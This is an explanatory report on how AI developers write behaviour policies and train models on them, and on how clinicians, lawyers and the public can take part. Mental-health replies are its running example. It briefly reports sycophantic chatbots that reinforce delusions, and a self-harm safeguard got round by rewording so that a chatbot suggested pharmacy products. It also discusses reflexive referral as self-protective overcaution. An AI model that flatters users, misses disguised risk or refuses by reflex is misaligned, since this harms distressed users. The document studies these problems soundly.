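# Expert panels and public participation in writing AI behaviour policies

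## What is a model behaviour policy, and how does it reach the model?

A model behaviour policy is a written set of rules, guidelines and aims for how an AI model should respond to the people who use it. The companies that build AI models write these policies, which range from matters of tone to what a model should answer when someone writes about suicide. Company staff do most of the drafting. Some developers have also turned to outsiders, among them clinicians, lawyers and members of the public, and have gathered their views through workshops, rating panels, votes and structured discussion. ("Policy" also has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning, a way of training by reward. The two are unrelated.)

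The models discussed here are language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of writing, from which it learns statistical patterns. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example that after the words "Once upon a", a model will probably produce "time". But the likeliest continuation can be one that nobody should receive, such as a recipe for anthrax. Developers therefore train the model further, which they call finetuning, to bring its answers closer to what people want and value. A behaviour policy states in ordinary language what finetuning should aim at.

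### The forms a policy takes

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its policy the Model Spec and published a first draft in May 2024. One rule in that draft said that on legal, medical and financial questions, the assistant should "equip the user with information without providing regulated advice". *Introducing the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2024) illustrates the rule with a user who gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The ideal answer explains that a sudden drop in blood pressure typically causes this, names common triggers and recommends seeing a doctor if the dizziness is frequent or severe. OpenAI marks as worse an answer that flatly states a diagnosis, "You have orthostatic hypotension." An example conversation like this one, used to discuss or test a rule, is called a scenario.

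OpenAI has since given each rule in the Spec an authority level, from root at the top through system, developer and user down to guideline. The higher level wins in a conflict. (A "developer" is a business that builds its own product on the model.) Nobody in a conversation can override a root rule, while even a hint can override a guideline about tone, so a rule's level can matter as much as its wording. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, and according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) it stands at root level. "Support users in mental health discussions" was only a user-level rule in the February 2025 version, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz records in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, so a user could explicitly set it aside.

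OpenAI rewrote the document again on 29 October 2026, regrouping its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Care includes following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This leaves open whose norms apply when a user is in distress and the assistant is not their therapist.

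Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its policy a constitution. The word has come to mean a policy that consists of principles and that a company uses directly in training. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude can provide emotional support while "showing that it cares about the person having other beneficial sources of ...". A rater would find this harder to check than whether a response contains a diagnosis, and the difference is deliberate. Askell and Carlsmith grant that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they prefer to cultivate judgement in most cases because rules fail to anticipate every situation. Their main intended reader is Claude, whereas OpenAI says that it writes the Spec mainly for humans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the October rewrite widened the gap between OpenAI's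 rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

The published text is not the whole policy in either company. Anthropic also gives Claude narrower guidelines, for instance on where to draw lines in medical, legal or psychological advice, and it may use some of them in training without publishing them widely. Two working documents often sit at this more detailed level. A taxonomy sorts sensitive conversations into types and describes good and bad answers to each; OpenAI has written such guides for mental health. A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a single answer, sometimes with points attached. (OpenAI also uses the phrase "decision rubrics" for lists of considerations that the model should weigh in grey areas. Those are not scoring sheets.)

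### Mental health as a hard case

Almost one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had turned to an AI chatbot for advice about their mental health in 2025, according to the *Science & Tech Spotlight* of 20 November 2026 from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The figure appears to come from a survey in *JAMA Pediatrics*. Moen's (2026) guide for parents, *ai chatbots and teens’ mental health*, gives the survey's result as 19.2% and adds that 63.3% of those young people had told no one. Many of them therefore had no adult who could correct a bad answer.

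Policy writers have few established practices to follow. GAO reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised no chatbot for mental health care. General-purpose chatbots tend to agree with users and reinforce their views, which is irritating in a discussion of holiday plans but can harm someone with a delusion. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the science on chatbots and mental health as complex. The model also has only the user's typed words to work from, and these may be vague.

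In an invented case, a user writes, "I haven't slept properly for weeks and I keep having dark thoughts. Any tips for getting to sleep?" Two people on a drafting team propose different rules.

The referral rule is "If a user mentions dark thoughts, hopelessness or self-harm, give crisis contacts and recommend professional help before anything else." A model that follows it might answer, "I'm sorry you're going through this. If you might hurt yourself, please call a crisis line or the emergency services now. A doctor or therapist can help with what you're describing."

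The question rule reads, "If a user's words could mean either low mood or suicidal thinking, respond to what they wrote and ask plainly which it is. Give crisis contacts if the reply suggests danger." A model following it might answer, "Weeks of bad sleep would wear anyone down. When you say dark thoughts, do you mean worries that get gloomier at night, or are you thinking about ending your life? Once I know, I can help with the sleep too."

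Under the referral rule, someone who lies awake over money is given a hotline number and no help with sleep, and may not bring the subject up again. A suicidal person who closes the laptop when asked the question leaves without a number to call. A team could have the model do both, but the number might make the question feel like a formality. Engineers are badly placed to settle this alone. They would need to know how often people use the phrase to mean suicide and what people do when a chatbot shows them a number. They would also have to judge which mistake is worse, which no clinical study can settle.

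Askell and Carlsmith warn about a rule similar to the referral rule. They fear that if Claude were trained to "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", even when this did not serve the person, the model would generalise the lesson and become more concerned with covering itself than with the user. They offer no experiment for this hypothesis in that passage. Relying on trigger words has a more concrete problem. In a chatbot test reported by Education Week (2025), ChatGPT directed a tester who mentioned self-cutting to mental health resources. When the tester wrote instead of "scratching" to "cope", with scars as a result, it suggested three pharmacy products. Two of the companies whose chatbots were tested objected that the test ignored other protections on their platforms.

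A taxonomy could classify the sleepless user's message as "ambiguous distress". A rubric for the reply might then give two points for asking directly about suicide and one for addressing the sleep problem, and subtract three for offering a diagnosis.

### From text to behaviour

Once the team has chosen a rule, it has several ways to get it into the model's answers. Companies combine them.

The quickest method is to give the model the rule at run time. The company or a developer places instructions ahead of the conversation, usually in a "system prompt" that the user does not see, and the model answers based on both the instructions and the user's message. The model itself does not change. OpenAI altered the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant this way in January 2026. Because a drafter can edit a sentence and see a new answer within seconds, this method also allows policy prototyping,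 in which a small group drafts a policy while repeatedly testing a model that has the draft as its instructions. However, the instructions work only as well as the model's existing training allows. In an example from OpenAI's first draft of the Spec, a developer has told a maths tutor to give only hints, and a pupil tells it to ignore that and solve the problem. A model poorly trained on conflicts of this kind would give the pupil the solution.

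A policy can also reach the model through human raters, a slower route that changes the model itself. In its *Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it planned to use the document as guidelines for data labelers in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but had not yet used the text in that form.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same message.
2. Raters who have studied the guidelines choose the better answer. Under the question rule, they would favour one that asks what "dark thoughts" means.
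3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score *r*. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer x to answer y is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_x − r_y)), so equal scores give 50% and a lead of one point gives about 73%.
4. Developers then adjust the language model, over many rounds, towards answers that earn high scores.

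The model learns from thousands of choices by people who have read the policy, so it doesn't need to be given the text. If those people interpret "ask plainly" differently, the reward model learns a mix of their interpretations.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a model to do much of the work of human raters. In its original form, the model answers a message, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it, and developers finetune the model on the rewrites. The model then produces pairs of answers, and a model decides which answer in each pair fits a principle better. Developers use these decisions, as they would human choices, to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Human raters still judge helpfulness. One sentence of principle can generate a vast number of comparisons, so a company can revise the sentence and run the process again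 without retraining a workforce. This makes the method well suited to principles from outside the company, and Anthropic has trained a model on a set that members of the public helped to write. But if the comparing model misreads a principle, it may misread it the same way every time. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic still uses its constitution directly in training, both to create synthetic data and to rank responses.

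OpenAI has also trained models to reason about the policy text, a technique it calls deliberative alignment. Developers give a model a user's message and the relevant part of the policy, and the model writes out how the policy applies before it answers. For the sleepless user, the model might reason that the phrase is ambiguous and that, under the rule, it should ask a question. A model judge, an AI model that scores another model's answers against a policy or rubric, selects the best examples. Developers then finetune the model on those examples with the policy text removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning follows, with the judge supplying the reward.

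None of this guarantees that the model will follow the document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something contrary to it, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in new situations. OpenAI writes that deliberative alignment helps but is "not a complete solution". *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, reports that after the October 2026 rewrite OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it was exploring new training methods.

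In December 2025, for example, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the Spec, and in August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens. By October, the watchdog group Common Sense Media had found that most of the product's safeguards failed (Chatterjee, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*). Not all of these failures count against the policy text or the training, because one was a failure to alert parents when users talked about self-harm, and alerts depend on software around the model.

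A model's behaviour sometimes changes before the policy text does. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-5 Instant with new training on signs of distress, guided by mental health experts. The Spec's expanded mental health guidance appeared on 27 October. OpenAI describes much of the work of writing the Spec as "translation" of work that already exists elsewhere in the company. An expert who advises on training may therefore affect users' conversations sooner than one who comments on the published document.

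### Where outsiders can contribute

People outside the company can enter this process at five points.

- They can help to define the problem. The Spec's section on self-harm did not extend to signs of delusion and mania until October 2025, and a clinician might have asked for that earlier.
- They can supply scenarios, especially awkward ones. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the October 2026 Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. People who have worked a crisis line, or called one, know what the difficult cases sound like.
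- They can draft, or comment on drafts. Anthropic sought feedback from external experts while writing its constitution, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. OpenAI opened its first draft to public comment for two weeks.
- They could approve the final text, though OpenAI describes an internal process for this. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from across the company's functions sign off on updates.
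- They can test the result. OpenAI published a set of scenario-based tests for the Spec in March 2026, and a group such as Common Sense Media can test a released product without asking the company's permission.

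## Why ask people outside the company, and which people?

Some people think a company should consult outsiders as well as its own staff when writing its policy, because outsiders have relevant knowledge, have a right to a say in rules that affect them, or are closer to the harm. Each reason supports consulting different people. A psychiatrist, for example, may know a great deal about suicide but have no better claim than anyone else to decide how much intrusion a user should put up with for the sake of safety.

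### Knowledge, and when a varied group has more of it

Developers rarely know how a suicidal person tends to open a conversation, or what a lawyer has to ask before answering a question about eviction. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers who write policies without specialists miss important safety concerns. The 22 clinicians and lawyers in the study went beyond the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic by specifying more exactly when a model should defer to a human expert and what it should find out early in a conversation. These additions are not necessarily good rules, but an engineer could easily have overlooked them.

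There is also a mathematical reason to ask several people instead of one. Suppose a drafting team asks three specialists how many of every 100 users who write "dark thoughts" are thinking about suicide. The specialists guess 20, 30 and 70, and the true number in this invented example is 35.

| Guess | Error | Squared error | Distance from the average guess (40) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
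| 20 | −15 | 225 | −20 | 400 |
| 30 | −5 | 25 | −10 | 100 |
| 70 | +35 | 1,225 | +30 | 900 |
| Mean of the column | | 491.7 | | 466.7 |

The average guess, 40, misses by 5, so its squared error is 25. That is exactly 491.7 − 466.7. The same relation holds for any set of numbers:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

To see why, call the truth *t*, the average guess *m* and any single guess *x*. The error *x* − *t* equals (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*). Squaring this gives (*x* − *m*)² + (*m* − *t*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*). The last term averages to zero over the whole group, because differences from an average cancel out. The average squared error is therefore the variance plus (*m* − *t*)², and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the identity.

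The specialist who guessed 70 was furthest from the truth, but without that guess the group's average would have been 25, which misses by 10 instead of 5. The disagreement helped because the errors fell on both sides of the truth. Had the same specialist said 100, the variance would have risen to 1,266.7, but the average squared error would have risen to 1,491.7 and the group would have missed by 15. So a new member helps when their mistakes offset those of the others, and three psychologists from the same training programme may all make the same mistake. The identity also doesn't guarantee that a group will beat its best member. The specialist who guessed 30 missed by 5, the same as the group, although nobody could have known that beforehand.

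This reasoning requires a correct answer to measure against, and a question such as "Is it worse to question a sleepless person needlessly or to miss a suicidal one?" has no agreed answer. A team can calculate how widely people's responses vary, but it has no error from which to subtract that variance. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) raises the same difficulty about Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Real voters almost never meet these conditions, though weaker versions of the theorem exist. The theorem could also be used to justify a panel made up entirely of experts. Applying it to a moral question assumes that the question has a correct answer, and uncertainty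 about whether one exists is a common reason for consulting the public.

### Legitimacy

Consulting outsiders on questions of value needs a different justification. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) starts from the fact that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about how to live. Even a developer who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone of it, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed. Gabriel concludes that developers should instead look for principles that people widely regard as fair, and describes three ways to do so. One is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons, as many traditions support human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. The third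 is to combine people's actual views by voting or discussion. A good argument can give people reason to accept a principle, but by voting for it they also endorse it.

Gabriel (2025) gives the procedure still more weight, arguing in *A Matter of Principle?* that the principles that come out of a fair process are the right ones for a model to follow. In Gabriel's view, telling a model to be "helpful, honest and harmless" leaves too much open and does not justify the model's behaviour to the people it affects.

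Steingrüber and Baum test the claim that rules chosen by experts coerce users, using the example of a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. The refusal restricts the user's freedom only if it is hard to shop another way, just as a vegan supermarket coerces nobody if there is a different supermarket nearby. By this reasoning, a chatbot company with several competitors owes its users less of a say than a monopoly would. I find that less convincing for someone in distress at three in the morning, who is unlikely to compare providers.

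They also argue that a vote or discussion has its own rules, which somebody has to justify before the result can justify anything, and that people who disagree deeply may agree only on principles too vague to guide a model. Gabriel acknowledges a similar problem in existing codes of AI ethics. A review of 84 documents found that they converged on words such as "fairness" but differed over what those words required. Public support for "be caring" doesn't settle what a model should do about "dark thoughts", so if legitimacy is the aim, participants have to judge specific cases.

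### Exposure to harm

People who suffer a harm may notice it before anyone else does. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which describes Anthropic's experiment with public principles, states in a footnote that those disproportionately harmed are well placed to recognise harms. The paper cites earlier scholarship for this claim and does not test it.

The case for asking people outside the company is most plausible when a transcript looks fine. A reply that politely gives a crisis number may seem faultless to a reviewer but dismissive to someone who has called that number twice and had to wait. That person need not be a typical user, because one report is enough to make a team investigate, though it can't show how common the problem is. Some harms also make it harder for users to notice them. A user whose delusion a chatbot has confirmed may be delighted with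 the conversation, and a sister or flatmate may be the first to worry.

### Do raters' backgrounds change their judgements?

If everyone judged AI answers alike, a company could ask whoever was nearest. Several large datasets let researchers check.

For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Most rating projects use three to five raters per item, but DICES used many more. In one part, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. In another, 173 people in India and the United States rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. Raters in some ethnic groups agreed with one another more than raters in others did. The researchers also excluded 19 careless raters and compared the crowd's majority verdict on the 350 conversations with that of in-house safety specialists. The verdicts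 differed for 34% of the conversations. Only the specialist rated the conversation unsafe in 30%, and only the crowd did in 4%. The specialists write the rating guidelines, so some of the gap may come from their familiarity with company rules.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk with 21 models and score the replies. One model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. The researchers then simulated groups of 100 people choosing one model for everybody. In the US data, all-white groups appeared to choose better for the population on average than representative groups did, but their choices left non-white people worse off.

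*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a newer and much larger study, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among answers that expressed different values. The researchers put the same questions to 21 models. The models' English answers clustered around secular and self-expressive values and matched only 41% of the human preferences. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", one person might want a reply that draws on faith and another a secular one. If every answer is secular, their ratings can't reveal that difference. Instructing a model to write four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets that contained a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. The choice of answers for a policy panel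 to discuss can therefore matter as much as the choice of members.

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings of gender-related exchanges from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than white participants. These percentages are regression estimates, not points on the rating scale. The differences carried over into training, where models finetuned on feedback from liberal, white or female raters scored 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness or toxicity than models finetuned on feedback from the contrasting group.

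HUMAINE, a study by Prolific, has the largest group of participants. Prolific supplies people for studies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model came second among Britons under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. On "trust, ethics and safety", however, participants declared a tie 65% of the time, possibly because they could choose their own topics and seldom chose dangerous ones.

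However, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that raters from different demographic groups were similarly inclined to favour particular traits. Its 550 raters chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios. Groups with the same average inclination could still disagree about individual scenarios, but the result suggests that background matters more for some tasks than for others.

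Background is also a poor guide to how any one person will judge a reply. Within each group that Ali and colleagues used for training, inter-rater reliability on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so one woman on a panel cannot represent women in general. None of these datasets focuses on people in mental distress, so we can't tell from them how much background would change judgements of a reply to the sleepless user.

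### Who should have a seat?

Clinicians are the obvious choice for mental health because they have seen many cases and know the research. However, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians' experience also comes from people who sought care or were brought to it, while many young people who ask chatbots for advice have never seen a clinician or told anyone else about their problems.

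People with lived experience of a condition or situation can say how a reply would have felt at the time. However, those well enough to attend a workshop may differ from those still in crisis, and one person's recovery is a weak basis for a general rule. Affected groups are a wider category that includes parents, partners and bereaved families who may never have used the chatbot. The arguments from legitimacy and exposure both support consulting them.

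A sample of the general public has the best claim to represent everyone, but its members usually know the least about the subject. It will also include few people with any given rare condition, so a majority vote can easily overlook them.

People from other countries know things that an American panel probably doesn't. Where attempting suicide is a crime, "call the emergency services" is risky advice. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a set of tests for AI safety across cultures, therefore has annotators judge answers by local law and customs. A company can also study what people in other countries ask chatbots. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations that 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan were paid to share.

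People disagree about who counts as an expert. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and use a narrow definition that requires at least two years of work with clients and an advanced degree, finished or in progress. This includes a doctoral student with two years of practice but excludes someone without a degree who has run a peer-support group for twenty years. The nine experts the team observed advising OpenAI all lived in the United States and had their highest degree in clinical psychology. In DICES, the experts were specialists in content safety. Steingrüber and Baum write about experts in ethics, whose knowledge, if it exists, is of a different kind. A company should state which field of expertise it means before it appoints experts.

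How much influence participants are offered also matters. In co-design, people without design training work with designers to make something, and the organisers want their expertise for that product. Participatory design uses similar methods but has the more political aim of redistributing power. It builds long relationships with participants and tries to let everyone work as equals. Feng and colleagues describe their work as co-design. Clinicians in a co-design workshop might improve the wording of the question rule. In participatory design, they could also ask whether the company should offer the chatbot to teenagers at all. Calling co-design "participatory design" promises participants influence they do not have, and some companies may want the consultation mainly for public relations.

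### When users and professionals want different things

Users and clinicians may want incompatible rules. Participants in PRISM rated models lower for refusing to engage and, to a lesser extent, for phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Some wanted humanlike models despite evidence of harm. Kirk and colleagues ask whether some preferences should therefore not count as "legitimate" feedback.

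In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) treat public input as a way to make a policy more representative, and expert input as a way to make it clearer and better informed. They admit that this division is a simplification. Professional standards, for instance, can reflect more than expertise. Therapists' habit of referring people onward is based on knowledge of what helps, but also on legal liability and the limits of a fifty-minute appointment, not all of which apply to a chatbot.

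So it helps to ask whether a conflict is about facts or about what people want. Users might object to the question rule because they fear that asking about suicide puts the idea into someone's head. That is a factual claim, and clinicians can supply the relevant research. Other users might accept the clinicians' facts and still want one place where nobody assesses them. Clinical training gives no special authority to overrule that wish, though the danger to life may be a good reason to overrule it.

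Steingrüber and Baum suggest dividing the work, so that different people can identify the relevant considerations, weigh them, and combine them into a verdict. For the sleepless user, clinicians could estimate how often the phrase signals danger. Members of the public, including some who have been asked the question themselves, could weigh the intrusion against the risk. Clinicians could then veto a rule that they can show to be dangerous. Somebody would still have to decide which disputes are factual, and professionals have an obvious interest in having their own preferences treated as factual matters.

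## How do clinicians and lawyers draft rules together?

Between January and April 2024, nine mental health specialists met online 19 times to help OpenAI decide how its models should answer people who write about their mental health. Feng and colleagues, who wrote *PolicyPad*, attended the workshops, ran some of them and later analysed the transcripts. AI companies rarely document how outside experts contribute to their policies, so this record is unusually detailed. It also led the researchers to design a different way of drafting policies.

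### The OpenAI workshops

Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and not everyone could come every time. OpenAI and its data partners recruited and paid the specialists, and OpenAI or one of its collaborators set the agenda.

In the earlier weeks the specialists mostly built taxonomies. They proposed labels for a collection of example messages, debated whether to merge or split the labels, and assigned one to each message. Later they wrote rules by going through proposals in a shared spreadsheet, suggesting changes, combining overlapping rules and voting on which they wanted. Some sessions included both kinds of work, and in the last three the specialists also tried out early versions of a drafting tool.

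The specialists had no model that followed their rules while they were drafting them. One specialist observed that playing down a client's feelings can sometimes help in therapy, but that a model would find it hard to tell when, so the group wrote a rule against it. Nobody checked what effect the rule had. A model that followed it might stop belittling people, but it might also stop reassuring someone that a racing heart after three coffees is common. Another specialist worried that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The group had internet access and could have tried its rules on a public chatbot, but the researchers never saw anyone do so. The researchers suspect that the specialists were too busy with the set activities or did not know how to give a chatbot standing instructions.

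Wording also took up a lot of time. *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (Feng, Cheong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the same workshops, quotes a participant who had been sorting rules into themes and found that naming the themes took "the bulk of our time". The facilitators thought that a language model could polish the phrasing afterwards. That is reasonable for style, but less so for a phrase such as "at risk", where the choice of words determines which users the rule covers.

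The specialists' discussions were most productive when they worked from scenarios. In one, a user mentioned "dark thoughts". One specialist wanted the model to ask how serious the thoughts were, how long the person had felt this way and what support they had. Another suggested asking the user to rate how safe they felt from zero to ten, in case they could not reach a professional quickly. A third wanted the model to ask what the user could afford before recommending therapy, so that it could direct people with little money to community services. These suggestions would be hard to derive from a general principle such as "be supportive". The specialists also used scenarios to find recurring faults in the model's answers, and turned some of these into rules.

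All the specialists said they enjoyed working together live and found it productive. One recalled being "adamant" about a point until a colleague raised something that had never occurred to them. The group could also settle some disagreements within minutes, such as what a user had probably meant. However, no second group worked separately for comparison, and people can agree quickly on a video call for reasons other than having found the right answer.

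OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether any label or rule from these workshops reached a model. OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*, a talk posted in April 2024, describes a system still being built to encode public input into model behaviour. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) credits more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers, rated responses or gave general advice, and explains that the company uses taxonomies to train and test its models. It does not mention the 2024 workshops. The company may have based its taxonomies on the specialists' work or started from scratch. The 2024 paper does not name the company or the field, and its quotations have bracketed substitutes where the specialists had referred to "dark thoughts" and therapy.

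### Policy prototyping

The researchers' remedy comes from product design, where designers build a rough version early, let people try it, and change it before anyone has spent much money. Governments find this difficult because a law can take years to show its effects. People can see the effects of a model's instructions without that wait, so Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024 that people drafting a policy should be able to test it in the same session. Their later paper sets out a four-step cycle.

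1. The group reads a small set of scenarios that resemble real conversations.
2. It agrees on "heuristics", which are short standards for the policy itself. One might be that every rule should make clear when it applies.
3. It drafts rules with those standards in mind.
4. It gives the draft to a model as instructions and looks at the model's answers to the scenarios. If something goes wrong, the group adds or changes a rule, a heuristic or a scenario, and tests again.

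The resulting policy is deliberately rough. A developer would still have to refine the wording, add examples and get legal approval. The researchers recommend prototyping after a model has had its basic safety training but before the developer pays to train it on the policy.

PolicyPad, which the team presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human–computer interaction, is a web tool for this process. Participants write in a shared document, as in Google Docs. Each also has a private sidebar with the scenarios and a model that uses the shared document as its instructions. The team chose Llama 3.3, an openly available model, because it performs reasonably well and has no detailed behaviour policy trained into it, so its training is less likely to conflict with the group's draft.

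Here is how three psychologists might use the tool for the sleepless user. The rule and the answers are invented, but the steps follow the tool's features.

In the scenario, the model answers the message about poor sleep and dark thoughts with five tips for sleeping better. One psychologist flags the answer, which turns the scenario's link in the shared document orange so the others will look at it.

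The clinicians and lawyers write the rule "If a user mentions dark thoughts, ask whether they are thinking about suicide" in a drafting block, a part of the document that people can see but the model ignores. Once they agree, they move the rule into the policy.

The clinicians and lawyers test the policy by saving it and having the tool generate new answers to every scenario. The sleepless user now gets the question, but so does a novelist who wanted help with a character's dark thoughts.

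The psychologists open the novelist's scenario for the whole group and delete the question from the model's answer. A second model, given the edit and the policy, suggests adding "when the thoughts appear to be the user's own". The psychologists accept the suggestion, save again and check both answers. One of them then continues the sleepless user's conversation in the sidebar and replies "I don't know, maybe" to the question to see what the model does next.

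Without the test, the psychologists might never have noticed the problem with the novelist. But they can only find such problems in the scenarios they test, and the first draft would have seemed fine if none of those had involved fiction.

### The PolicyPad experiment

Feng and colleagues recruited 22 people to test whether the tool helped, ten from mental health and twelve from law, and divided them into eight groups of two to four. The mental health participants had an average of 10.5 years of practical experience, and the legal participants had 5.6. Five of the mental health participants had already commented on early versions of PolicyPad in the OpenAI workshops.

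Each group had 25 minutes to write one part of a policy with PolicyPad and 25 minutes to write another with a simpler editor. One part covered the model's tone and the other its "guardrails", meaning firm limits for safety or legal reasons. The researchers varied the order of the tools and topics. The simpler editor had the same shared document and model in a sidebar, but lacked built-in scenarios and heuristics, shared editing of the model's answers, and suggested rules. Groups using it could ask for a separate document listing users' opening messages.

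The researchers then counted how many of the groups' statements were novel, meaning that they added something to OpenAI's Model Spec, the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution and a set of principles from earlier workshops with lawyers. GPT-4.1 first checked each statement against three definitions of novelty. Two of the researchers then read the statements that met all three and made the final decision. They counted 40 novel statements written with PolicyPad (51.9% of all statements written with it) and 10 written with the simpler editor (18.2%). Those percentages imply totals of 77 and 55, so the groups also wrote more statements with PolicyPad.

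Much of the new material concerned when the model should hand over to a person. One mental health group allowed the model to offer empathy and reassurance but wanted it to refer the user to a therapist once the conversation called for a specific treatment, such as exposure therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A legal group wanted it to answer "what can I do" questions and leave "what should I do" questions to a lawyer.

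One mental health group and two law groups wanted the model to warn people early that the conversation might not be confidential. The mental health group added that the model should then ask whether the user had any questions about this, as its members do with their own clients. Two groups recommended motivational interviewing, in which a therapist helps people find their own reasons to change, partly by reflecting back what they say. Both ruled it out in high-risk situations. Another group said that in a crisis the model should give the helpline details with little extra text.

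Several groups also wanted the model to ask more before it helped. One legal group wanted it to require the user's jurisdiction before giving a full answer, since the law may differ between states. Another wanted it to withhold help if it could not establish essentials such as the date and place of an alleged offence. Two mental health groups wanted a fuller risk assessment at the start, and one of them listed questions about how long the problem had lasted, how distressing it was and what the person had already tried.

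A therapist can ask these questions during a first appointment that the client expects to last an hour, but someone who has typed one sentence about insomnia may give up after the third question. The PolicyPad groups could see that the model had started to follow their rules, but not whether a distressed person would keep typing. PRISM's participants disliked refusals, so rules like these would need testing with users as well as experts.

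### What could explain the difference?

The two annotators often disagreed at first about what was novel. Their Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-rater reliability, was 0.41. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if chance alone would have made the two annotators agree on half the statements, a kappa of 0.41 would mean that they agreed on about 70%. They mostly disagreed about how to interpret "novel". They resolved all but two disagreements by discussion and counted those two statements as not novel. Both annotators belonged to the team that built PolicyPad, and independent annotators would have been more convincing. Still, the gap between 40 and 10 is large, and the annotators' uncertainty alone probably does not explain it.

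It is harder to tell which part of PolicyPad produced the gap. The simpler editor lacked built-in scenarios, and the OpenAI workshops had already suggested that scenarios prompt people to write rules. Perhaps adding a printed sheet of complete conversations to the simpler editor would have closed much of the gap. The groups also had a 15-minute introduction to PolicyPad, including time to try its features, but only five minutes for the simpler editor.

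Some of the novelty may also have come from the model's suggested rules. After participants edited an answer, the model proposed rules, and they accepted every one. One participant explained that the suggestions gave the group ideas even when they "weren't necessarily dead on". This need not be a problem, since the experts had already shown what they wanted through their edits, and one said that the suggestions helped put thoughts into words. But a company that advertises a policy as written by clinicians should know how many of its sentences the clinicians approved but did not write.

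The statements also weren't independent, because they came from eight groups whose members heard each other's ideas. One inventive group could have raised the total considerably. Members rarely challenged each other, and the researchers think people may have wanted to seem accommodating, especially with new colleagues. Anonymous rating rounds are one remedy. All the participants except two of the lawyers lived in the United States, so a rule about confidentiality may not suit users elsewhere.

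PolicyPad may lead to more novel rules, but novel rules aren't necessarily better. After the sessions, participants rated a policy from another group in their own field on whether it covered important considerations and whether they agreed with it. Scores did not differ significantly between the tools, and the reported score on both questions was 4 out of 5 for each tool. With so few raters, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but it provides no evidence that colleagues preferred the policies from PolicyPad. A rule could also be new to the published documents but familiar to the companies, since neither company publishes its whole policy.

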